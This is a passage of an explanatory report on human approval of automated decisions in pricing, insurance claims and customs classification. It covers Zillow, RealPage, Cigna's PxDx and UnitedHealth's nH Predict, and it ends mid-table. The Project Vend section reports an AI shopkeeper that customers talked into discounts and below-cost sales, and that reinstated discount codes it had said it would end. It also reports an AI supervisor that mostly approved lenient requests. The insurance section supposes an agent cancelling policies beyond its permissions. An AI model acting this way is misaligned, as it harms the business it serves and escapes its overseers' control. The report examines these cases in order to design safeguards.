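At Zillow, an algorithm estimated each home's value, and more than 100 analysts checked the estimates against sales of similar homes, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021). These checks reduced the risk of overpaying but made it harder to buy many homes quickly. The analysts' figure was only one input to the price. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), computer models then forecast the resale value, and an inspection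 determined how much to deduct for repairs.

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises investors' allegations that Zillow removed pricing experts from the initial offer in some markets in February 2021. That spring, the company was earning more per home than it wanted but buying too few. It responded with "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with its rival Opendoor.

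People familiar with the matter told Parker and Putzier that Zillow built automatic increases into its system, one of which could add up to 7% to an offer. Analysts were routinely overruled. Some employees complained in meetings and on internal channels, but the company did little or told them that the model was working as intended.

A 7% increase on a home that an analyst valued at $400,000 adds $28,000, three and a half times the $8,000 that a 2% profit would bring. If the analyst's approval had applied only to the exact amount, as in the bakery example, someone would have had to approve the extra $28,000.

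The increase was a pricing policy, which executives were entitled to adopt. But Zillow seems to have lacked a limit on its total exposure that would have stopped the purchases. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, more than 3,800 in the second and 9,680 in the third, while price growth was slowing and repairs were falling behind.

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. According to a 2024 US District Court order, it expected to write down its homes by as much as $569 million. The company blamed its inability to forecast house prices. The added percentages probably made the losses worse, but the published evidence does not show by how much. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal against a ruling that let investors sue as a group (*Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*). That decision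 did not settle whether the investors' allegations are true.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend tested an AI that could set prices and grant discounts on its own. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Claude also chose the stock and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the shelves.

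The shop lost money. Claude quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, Claude announced that it would end the codes, but it brought them back within days. A price floor in the payment software would have prevented the sales below cost, whatever customers wrote to Claude.

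In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models did better. The shop's software now showed Claude what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the new procedures had helped but the supervisor had not helped much.

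Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same mistakes may not recur. But a supervising AI that accommodates customers as readily as the shopkeeper did will still approve bad deals. A shop could therefore require a person to approve any discount above a set amount.

### When weak approval becomes a legal problem

Competitors are not allowed to agree on prices, even if they use the same software. A firm that decides for itself whether to accept a recommended price can argue that it acted independently. That argument is harder to make if the firm accepts the software's prices automatically.

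In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, and that RealPage discouraged customers from departing from its recommendations. An "auto-accept" setting let rents take effect without anyone reviewing them. A property manager who wanted to reject a recommendation had to give a reason, and RealPage's pricing advisers could take the disagreement to the manager's superior. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to set their own rents.

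Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that held back price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit liability.

Most of these terms concern data. Even if property managers had carefully examined every recommended rent, they would still have been using competitors' information without being able to see it. A firm therefore needs someone to approve the software's data sources before it adopts the software, and again when the vendor changes them.

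California has since made it legally risky to pressure firms into accepting recommended prices. Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data. It bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. A vendor that penalises customers for overriding recommendations could violate the ban on coercion.

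New York passed two narrower laws in 2025. One bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. The other requires most businesses that set prices using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to disclose this beside the price. Neither law requires a person to approve individual prices. But a business cannot reliably disclose this unless it knows which of its prices depend on personal data, so whoever approves the pricing policy has to find that out before the system goes live.

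## Who may deny an insurance claim or set a premium when AI reads the file?

In American health insurance, software may usually approve treatment, but only a doctor or other clinician may refuse it as medically unnecessary. Fewer rules govern who may deny a claim for a damaged car or house, and hardly any require a person to approve an individual premium. A clinician's signature does not always settle who made the decision. In the two leading lawsuits over automated denials, the insurers had doctors in the process all along, but the patients argue that those doctors did not really decide.

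### What insurers use AI for

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, has surveyed four kinds of insurer.

| Insurance | Published | Insurers surveyed | Share using AI, planning to or exploring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2022 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% |

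Among the car insurers, 70% named claims as a use, 49% fraud detection, 27% pricing and 18% underwriting, which is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. The surveys include planned systems as well as working ones, so they overstate use at the time. They are also old for this technology, and the first predates the language models that now read medical records and repair quotes. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health policy research organisation, describes the use of AI in claims review as growing.

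### Software pays, a person refuses

Many insurers let software pay a claim but require a person to deny one. Lemonade, an American home and renters' insurer, publicised an early example in which its software ran 18 fraud checks on a claim for a stolen coat and paid it within three seconds. The company says it never lets AI decline a claim. Allianz, by contrast, has a person approve every payout for spoiled food.

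American health insurers have made a similar promise about prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. In June 2025, members of the trade association AHIP pledged to issue at least 80% of their electronic approvals in real time in 2027, and to have medical professionals continue reviewing every refusal made on clinical grounds.

UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes in detail how the company's subsidiary naviHealth reviews stays in nursing facilities. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. At naviHealth, too, people give the approvals, but only some of them may refuse coverage.

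A tool called nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and help choose the next review date. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician. Only a medical director may deny coverage. According to UnitedHealth, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

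naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or about 16 coordinators for each director. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a director who spent six hours on reviews would have about 22 minutes per case. At four referrals a day, the director would have about five and a half minutes. Earlier or more frequent review dates produce more referrals, so the estimate can affect the director's work even if the director never sees it.

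More frequent reviews also give the insurer more chances to end a patient's coverage by mistake. If each review carried a 5% chance of a wrong refusal, a patient reviewed four times would face about a 19% chance of at least one.

### Ways to refuse without a denial

An insurer that reserves denials for people can still leave customers worse off through steps that its software takes alone.

A low automatic offer can escape human review. Suppose a car repair costs $3,200 and the software offers $2,400 within a minute. If the insurer classifies the offer as a payment, no person looks at it, and a customer who needs the car may accept and lose $800. The insurer can prevent this by treating any payment below the claimed amount as a partial denial, which a person must approve. Because some customers exaggerate their losses, that rule would send many more files to approvers, so it makes sense to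 exempt payments within perhaps 5% of the claim.

Delay is harder to notice. Suppose software approves 8,000 of 10,000 claims on the first day and sends the other 2,000 to a team that can handle 100 a day. The last customer waits 20 working days. An insurer that keeps its money while claims wait has little financial reason to hire more approvers. Meanwhile, a patient who needs treatment this week may have to go without it.

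Software can also keep asking for documents. If one customer in five gives up at each request, 49% will have given up after three, without the insurer sending a denial letter. A sensible rule would let the software ask once, with a complete list, and require a person to approve any second request. The insurer should also count the customers who drop out at this stage, because override and denial rates will not include them.

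### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to flag claims in which the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former executives, that Cigna's doctors rejected these claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), the investigation found that the doctors refused more than 300,000 payments over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

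At that speed, the doctors spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 claims. Spending three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 60 doctors reviewing for six hours every working day. The average probably overstates the attention each patient received, because a doctor who rejects a batch with one click does not spend even a second on any particular patient.

Cigna has called PxDx a simple sorting tool, not AI, that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also points out that the check happens after treatment, so it cannot stop anyone from receiving care. That fairly distinguishes PxDx from prior authorisation, though a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill.

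Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say they are challenging doctors' use of the PxDx algorithm to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued that two of the plaintiffs had not had their claims denied through PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd let the case continue in March 2025, but InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he rejected some claims as too late and held that three plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue, over PxDx.

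Two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained by August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they and Cigna proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October for permission to represent other patients. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by then, and its witnesses were also answering questions for a parallel case in Connecticut. The court has set the California trial for 30 November 2027, so the allegation that the doctors' review was meaningless remains unproven as of December 2026.

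### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

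The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended. According to their complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), staff had to follow the tool's rigid criteria under threat of dismissal. The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of the claim denials were reversed on appeal, and that patients who won an appeal were immediately denied again.

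Many news stories wrongly call the first of those figures a "90% error rate". Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that it covers only denials that patients challenged, and that about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the 18 reversals were the only errors, to nearly 100%, if every unchallenged denial was also wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for all denials, but very ill patients may be less likely to appeal, however good their case.

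Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage programme give a firmer minimum for the share of denials that are reversed. According to Potter, its insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least 9.6% of all denials, or some 300,000, were reversed. Some were reversed because documents arrived late, so not all of these denials were mistakes when the insurer made them.

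The reported pressure on staff may matter more than the tool's accuracy. Potter cites reporting by the health news site STAT, based on naviHealth's internal documents. According to STAT, the company set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave a coordinator little room to act on what the facility's nurses reported.

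UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that medical directors have never relied on the tool to refuse prior authorisation, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023. The company still uses the tool to plan discharges and help schedule reviews for patients already in nursing facilities.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two contract claims to proceed, on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care. A statement in an insurance policy about who makes decisions can create a duty even where no AI law applies. The court also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal because, if their allegations were true,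 repeated denials and last-minute payments would make doing so virtually impossible.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It did not have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth began using both in 2019, so the increase alone does not show which of them caused it.

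The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may slip because, at a hearing in September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and invited both sides to propose a new schedule.

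### A doctor's signature in both cases

If the allegations are right, the two approval steps failed at different points. Cigna's doctors had the authority to reject PxDx's proposals but did not look at the evidence. A minimum review time and a record of which documents each doctor opened would have revealed the problem within a day. At naviHealth, a physician might have studied every file carefully and still seen a case shaped by a coordinator under pressure to match the projection. Detecting that would require examining the coordinators' targets and comparing the cases they referred with the ones they approved, because the physician's screen would not reveal it.

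The arrangement UnitedHealth describes is much better than Cigna's. It separates the power to approve from the power to deny, gives new medical directors eight to twelve weeks of training and requires an individual review. The trial has to settle whether UnitedHealth followed it in practice.

### What the laws require of the person

American laws on health insurance denials agree that a person must decide, but they demand different things of that person.

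| Rule | Who decides | What the person must do | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Review the case before the denial goes out, taking account of the patient's history and doctor's recommendation | A predicted length of stay alone cannot end care |
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical need |
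| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | A person, under a physician's direction | Offer the treating provider a chance to discuss the case first, under an older rule | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Review each medical denial individually and use independent judgement | The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

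California's wording covers delaying and modifying care as well as denying it, which closes two of the gaps described earlier. It also applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer there cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its system is too simple to count as AI. A refusal sent to a doctor must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, so the treating doctor knows whom to call to dispute it. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a signature.

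Arizona's rule directly addresses deference to software but may be hard to enforce, because a medical director who glances at the chart before agreeing with the software has not relied "solely" on it. The Texas rule is stricter as written. If "partly" covers a score that steers a file towards refusal, an insurer could not use AI to sort cases that way, although the law permits software for administrative support and fraud detection. Courts will have to determine when sorting a case counts as part of deciding it.

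The February 2024 federal guidance on Medicare Advantage comes closest to the facts alleged about nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it must reassess the patient's condition before it ends coverage. A plan that based coverage on a large data set instead of the patient's own records would break the rules.

None of these rules sets a minimum number of minutes per case. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but might in four minutes if the file is short. New statutes also work only if they are enforced. According to InsuranceNewsNet, the Cigna plaintiffs argue that California law already required individual examination of claims in 2022, well before SB 1120.

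Most of this legislation concerns medical care. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a bill, A5494, that would extend the idea to home, car and flood insurance. AI could assist, but an insurer could not let it make the final decision to deny a claim. Each violation could cost up to $5,000. That is a weak deterrent for a single claim, because an insurer that wrongly denies a $5,000 claim gains $4,400 on average in the earlier example, while a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 penalty costs it $500 on average. The deterrent is stronger if the regulator examines the system itself, since 10,000 automated denials could bring penalties of up to $50 million.

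Barring AI from making the final decision to deny a claim would not necessarily prevent an offer of $2,400 for a $3,200 repair. Low offers may be a larger problem than denials in car and home insurance, where disputes are often about the amount.

### The case for fewer human denials

Insurers reasonably complain that the debate treats every refusal as suspect. UnitedHealth notes in its filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that the federal agency in charge considers such reviews an important way to reduce inappropriate care. Premiums and taxes pay for unnecessary weeks in a nursing facility. But the laws above still let insurers refuse, as long as a qualified person makes the decision, and refusals are a small part of the work.

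If a physician spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the 3.2 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, the reviews would take about 1.07 million hours, or the work of roughly 810 physicians at six hours a day and 220 days a year. Reviewing an equal number of cases that end in approval would raise that to about 1,600 physicians. At $200 an hour, each review would cost about $67, which is little compared with several weeks of nursing care but more than the price of some laboratory tests. For very cheap items, paying without review may be better.

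A second complaint is that the human reviewer may be worse than the software, and the results of Microsoft's diagnostic system make this a serious concern. But under a law that leaves the final refusal to a physician, an insurer can still use such a system to protect patients. The system could read every file that a physician is about to refuse and look for reasons to pay. Since software may approve claims, it could even release some of those payments itself. This would lead to more wrong payments, which the insurer could limit by capping the amount the software may approve.

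Some denials involve no medical or practical judgement. If a home policy ended in March and the storm came in June, a person adds little by confirming that the policy had ended. The health laws mostly don't cover such denials, because those laws concern medical need. But the AI may have read the wrong policy or missed a renewal payment that the bank delayed. An insurer could let fixed rules decide when the policy's end date and the date of the damage both come directly from its own records, and send the case to a person when AI has extracted either date from a document. The customer should be able to reach a person in either case.

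### Premiums and the decision to insure

Someone approving an individual premium has less to decide. In much of American car and home insurance, companies file their rating formulas with state regulators and must then apply them consistently. An underwriter who thinks $1,800 is too much for a particular driver usually cannot charge $1,500 instead. But if the accident on the driver's record belongs to someone else, the underwriter can correct the record and run the formula again. Approving the formula therefore matters more than approving each quote, as with retailers' pricing policies.

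Customers can point out such mistakes only if they know that a decision went against them. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to tell customers when it charges them more because of a credit report. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that this duty can apply to a customer's first premium if it is higher than it would have been without the report.

Under the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023 and since taken up by about half the states, each insurer should have a written programme for AI, with senior managers responsible for it, checks on outside vendors, and records that a regulator can inspect. The controls should match the possible harm to consumers, and one factor is how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer that lets AI refuse applicants on its own should therefore test it more thoroughly than one whose underwriters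 decide. The bulletin does not require a person to approve each refusal or premium. It relies on existing laws against unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices, which apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

A Connecticut proposal would go further by requiring insurers to keep testing their AI systems and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

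Continuous testing can reduce the number of customers who receive a wrong premium before an insurer finds a fault. Suppose an insurer issues 120,000 quotes a year, and a data supplier changes its format in January, which raises the share of wrong premiums from 1% to 3%. An annual test in December would find the problem after about 2,400 extra customers had received a wrong premium. Monthly tests would limit this to about 200, provided that each test was large enough to distinguish 3% from 1%. A sample of 50 quotes would be too small, because at a 3% error rate it has a 22% chance of containing no errors.

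A halting mechanism lets an insurer stop an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. An agent allowed to prepare renewals might start cancelling policies because this improves the results it is meant to optimize. The insurer can prevent that without having someone review every renewal. The policy system can refuse cancellations that no person has approved, raise an alarm when the agent attempts one, and let the employee on duty suspend the agent. That employee also needs to be able to restore any cover that has already lapsed, because a driver without insurance may have an accident the same afternoon.

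In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, issued an opinion on the insurance uses of AI that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as setting car and home premiums. It sets out what supervisors should expect from insurers under existing insurance law, without adding new legal duties. These expectations include fair treatment of customers, good data, records, explanations, human oversight and security. Insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do and then choose controls in proportion. A tool that sorts incoming mail needs much lighter controls than one that prices home insurance for a million customers.

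EIOPA applies human oversight to the AI system's whole life, from design to retirement. This oversight involves compliance staff, actuaries and auditors as well as whoever handles the individual case. For premiums, this is more useful than having someone approve each quote at the last minute, because an actuary comparing thousands of quotes can discover that customers in one district pay too much, which an underwriter can't see from a single quote.

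### One refusal from start to finish

Ruth, a hypothetical 81-year-old with a Medicare Advantage plan, is in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Medicare covers the stay only while she needs daily skilled care that she can't practically get elsewhere. The table shows how her insurer could use a prediction tool and still have a physician make the decision.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
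|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prediction tool | It estimates an 18-day stay, and the insurer starts arranging equipment for Ruth's home |
| 14 | Coordinator | A nurse collects the therapy notes, doubts that Ruth still needs daily care and refers the case |
| 15 | Physician | The physician reads the notes and the treating doctor's recommendation without seeing the estimate |
| 15 | Physician | After calling the facility, the physician decides that therapy at home three times a week is enough, and records why |
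| 16 | Facility | Ruth receives notice that coverage will end on day 18, with instructions for an appeal |
| 17 | Ruth | She appeals to an independent reviewer |

The physician's reason should be specific enough for Ruth's doctor to dispute: "Climbs four stairs with a rail since day 12; daughter at home; therapy needed three times a week." If the daughter works nights, Ruth's doctor can say so. According to UnitedHealth's filing, patients in this position receive a detailed explanation only if they appeal. An insurer could send that explanation with the first notice, so that Ruth knows what she would be arguing against.

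If the reviewer decides in Ruth's favour, the insurer keeps paying, and its software blocks any new refusal unless the coordinator enters a fact that has changed since the last refusal. Without that block, Ruth could face the cycle of denial and appeal that the Minnesota plaintiffs describe. The insurer also tells the physician about the reversal and checks whether the reviewer had documents that the physician lacked before counting it as an error.

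Since few patients appeal, the insurer can't judge its refusals by the appeals alone. It could have other physicians do a blind review of 300 refusals that nobody challenged. If they would have approved 30, about 10% of the unchallenged refusals were probably wrong, with a likely range of 7% to 14%. The insurer would owe those 30 patients a new decision and payment for any care they had bought themselves. It would then have to look for the same mistakes in the refusals outside the sample.

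## Who answers for a customs declaration that AI helped prepare?

The importer answers for a customs declaration, even if a broker filed it and software chose the tariff code. American customs law requires reasonable care but has no express rule that a person must approve what AI proposes. Reasonable care is hard to prove if the firm cannot show how it checked the code.

### What an importer declares

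A declaration states what the goods are, what they are worth and where they come from. Customs authorities use all three to work out the duty.

The *tariff code* identifies the goods and sets the duty rate. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a single code can determine whether a product is subject to only ordinary duties or to substantial extra duties as well.

The *customs value* usually starts from the price paid, but the importer must add some costs that the invoice leaves out. For example, if a toy company gave its manufacturer a free mould, part of the mould's cost belongs in the value of the toys. AI that reads only the invoice has no information about the mould.

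*Origin* is the country where a factory made the goods or last transformed them substantially, which may not be the country that shipped them. Errors about where value was added can also be expensive. KPMG (2025) described a rule under which importers who overstate a car's American content could owe a 25% tariff on the full value of that car and of all similar models they import.

In the United States, an importer usually files an entry to get the goods released. Within ten working days, it files an entry summary with the tariff code, the value and the estimated duty. Filing the summary is the main point at which the importer commits to a tariff code.

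### One phone film, two possible codes

More than 200 customs administrations use the Harmonized System, a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. They share the first six digits of each code, and countries add their own digits after that. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,612 six-digit categories. The table shows how a code is built for a plastic film that protects a phone screen.

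| Digits | Meaning | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Plastics and plastic articles | Shared worldwide |
| 3919 | Self-adhesive plastic sheets, film and other flat shapes | Shared worldwide |
| 3919.90 | Those that are not in rolls up to 20 cm wide | Shared worldwide |
| Digits 7 and 8 | National category that fixes the duty rate | United States |
| Digits 9 and 10 | Finer category for trade statistics | United States |

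Classifiers determine which code fits by applying six general rules of interpretation in order. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply these rules to an online listing for "hydrogel film" made of TPU, a plastic. Rule 1 starts from the wording of the four-digit headings and the official notes to each chapter. Two headings seem to fit, 3919 for self-adhesive film and 3926 for other plastic articles. Rule 3(a) gives priority to the more specific description, which is 3919. Rule 6 repeats the process for the six-digit categories and leads to 3919.90. However, the experts who had labelled the same product for a benchmark chose 3926.90.

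The most important judgement, whether the film is self-adhesive, comes before any of these rules. The listing that Zhang and colleagues quote does not mention an adhesive, so their software apparently inferred one. If the film clings to the glass without adhesive, the argument for 3919 fails. An approver who reads only the software's reasoning will see the right rules applied to a fact that nobody has checked. The approver would do better to ask the supplier or peel a sample off its backing.

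### Reasonable care and the price of a wrong code

Section 1484 of the US customs statute requires the importer of record to use reasonable care when declaring the tariff code, value and other details. The importer of record is normally the owner or buyer of the goods, or a broker they appoint.

Copying another company's customs codes can lead to errors. Trade Treasury Payments' *Request for information issued by the US Customs and Border Protection* describes a luxury retailer that relied on codes from its European suppliers. A consultancy reviewed 3,500 of its products and found 98% of the codes wrong for the American market. European and American codes share only their first six digits, so even a correct European code is incomplete in the United States. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) did not fine the retailer but warned that it might seize goods or impose penalties next time.

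Section 1592 sets the penalties for material false statements. These penalties can grow when an error is repeated across shipments. For example, AI might give the phone film a code with a 5% duty when the right code carries 12% (both rates are invented). If the importer brings in 50 shipments a year, each worth $40,000, it underpays $2,800 on each, or $140,000 over the year.

| Level of fault | Maximum penalty when duty went unpaid | For the phone films |
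|---|---|---|
| Negligence: a lack of reasonable care | Twice the unpaid duty | $280,000 |
| Gross negligence: disregard for the facts and the law | Four times the unpaid duty | $560,000 |
| Fraud: a deliberate false statement | The goods' value on the US market | Probably over $2 million |

The penalties for negligence and gross negligence also cannot exceed the goods' value on the US market. The importer owes the $140,000 in duty whether or not CBP imposes a penalty. It would have owed the same duty with a correct declaration, but it has already sold the films at prices based on a 5% duty rate.

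A false statement can bring a penalty even if no duty went unpaid, up to 20% of the goods' dutiable value for negligence and 40% for gross negligence. For $2 million of films, the maximum for negligence is $400,000, which is more than the maximum for a negligent error that cost the government $140,000.

In a negligence case, the government must prove that the statement was false, and the importer must then prove that it was not negligent. A dated note that the supplier confirmed the adhesive is therefore far better evidence for the importer than a log entry that someone clicked "approve".

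Under a provision much older than today's AI, clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligence, and an electronic system's unintentional repetition of a clerical error does not by itself create such a pattern. This could protect an importer whose software copied a mistyped digit into 50 declarations. It probably would not protect one whose AI misinterpreted heading 3919, because that is an error about what the tariff means.

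The best time to check a code is before its first use, because any error will repeat on later shipments. Suppose a human classifier spends two hours on each new code, at $100 an hour, and catches 60% of errors. If AI gets one new code in ten wrong, the $200 review pays for itself once an error costs more than about $3,300, ignoring any correct codes that the classifier changes to wrong ones. An importer would underpay by more than that on two shipments of film.

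### What a broker must supervise

Many importers hire a *customs broker*, a person or firm licensed to handle customs business for others. *Customs Brokers*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires brokers to tell clients that the importer still owes customs charges if it pays the broker and the broker fails to pass the money on. A broker that knows a client has made an error must promptly tell the client and explain how to correct it.

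Licensed brokers must also exercise "responsible supervision and control" over the firm's customs business. CBP may consider 13 factors in judging this, including staff training and instructions, the volume and type of business, the share of filings that CBP rejects, and access to the current tariff. It may also consider whether enough licensed brokers are available for employees to consult, and how often a licensed broker audits employees' work. The remaining factors mostly concern visits to branch offices, prompt payment, communication, and how closely the licensed broker is involved in the business.

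None of the factors mentions AI, and several refer only to employees. Still, a broker that lets AI prepare entries would have trouble justifying auditing the software's work less than a new clerk's. A low rejection rate is a weak defence, because an entry with the wrong code may be accepted if that code exists in the tariff.

The workload limits how closely one person can supervise. If AI prepares 2,000 entries a day, reading each for one minute would take a broker more than 33 hours. Auditing 40 random entries for nine minutes each would take six hours. If 1% of entries are wrong, one day's sample has a 33% chance of including an error, and five days' samples have an 87% chance of including at least one. Daily audits could reveal a recurring fault within a week or two, but they would not stop most individual errors.

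### Ruling H350722: who needs a licence

On 16 January 2026, CBP ruled on which of a foreign online platform's services to importers counted as "customs business", the work that only a licensed broker may do for someone else. The platform had no broker's licence. The table follows accounts by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg and by Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*.

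| What the platform did | CBP's answer |
|---|---|
| Connected importers with licensed brokers | Allowed, but importers and brokers must arrange the power of attorney directly |
| Scanned shipping documents and picked out data for the entry | Needs a licence |
| Used AI to suggest codes of up to six digits | Allowed |
| Used AI to suggest eight or ten digits to customers whose broker files through the platform | Needs a licence |
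| Submitted Form 5106, which registers an importer | Needs a licence |
| Hosted a chat between importers and brokers | Could expose brokers' confidential client records |

CBP allows six-digit suggestions because it regards them as general information, separate from any actual import. The six-digit limit applies regardless of how difficult the classification is. For example, the choice between 3919 and 3926 for the phone film is disputed, but unlicensed software may suggest an answer because the two codes differ within the first four digits.

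An earlier ruling shows that the issue is who does the work, whether or not they use AI. In *Use of an Unlicensed Data Entry Company* (2023), ruling H326926 by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a licensed broker called Heizwerthy wanted employees of an unlicensed company abroad to read invoices and type the relevant data into Heizwerthy's software. Heizwerthy would then audit and correct the data and file the entry. CBP refused because choosing the data and typing it in was already customs business, even if the broker approved the result. CBP relied on a 2009 ruling that had reached the same result for a contractor with text-recognition software.

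The 2026 ruling concerned an unlicensed company working for others, but some companies read more into it. Thomson Reuters, which sells software for this work, concludes in *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* that "a human-in-the-loop isn't optional. It's a legal requirement." An importer that acts only for itself needs no licence, so it may use its own AI to classify goods to all ten digits. A different law still requires it to take reasonable care, and human review is the obvious way to show that it has.

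The rules for software vendors are less clear. According to Finn, the ruling may allow a tool that gives only general guidance, operates separately from broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Diaz and Pirson (2026) read it more strictly and say that an unlicensed company's AI cannot provide more than the first six digits of a code if the result may be used in a customs entry. A disclaimer alone is weak protection. The law firm GDLSK describes a seller that gave its customers ten-digit codes, which CBP considered customs business even though the seller told them to have an expert verify the codes.

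### How accurate is AI at classification?

The best public tests use models that are now old. In *ATLAS* (September 2025), Yuvraj and Devarakonda tested several models on 200 products from CBP's published rulings and trained their own model on about 18,000 others. In *HSCodeComp* (October 2025), Yang, Lan and colleagues tested models and agents on 632 products from a large shopping site. Zhang and colleagues used the same products in May 2026, with software that takes the AI through the tariff in six fixed stages.

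| Products | System | Six digits right | Ten digits right |
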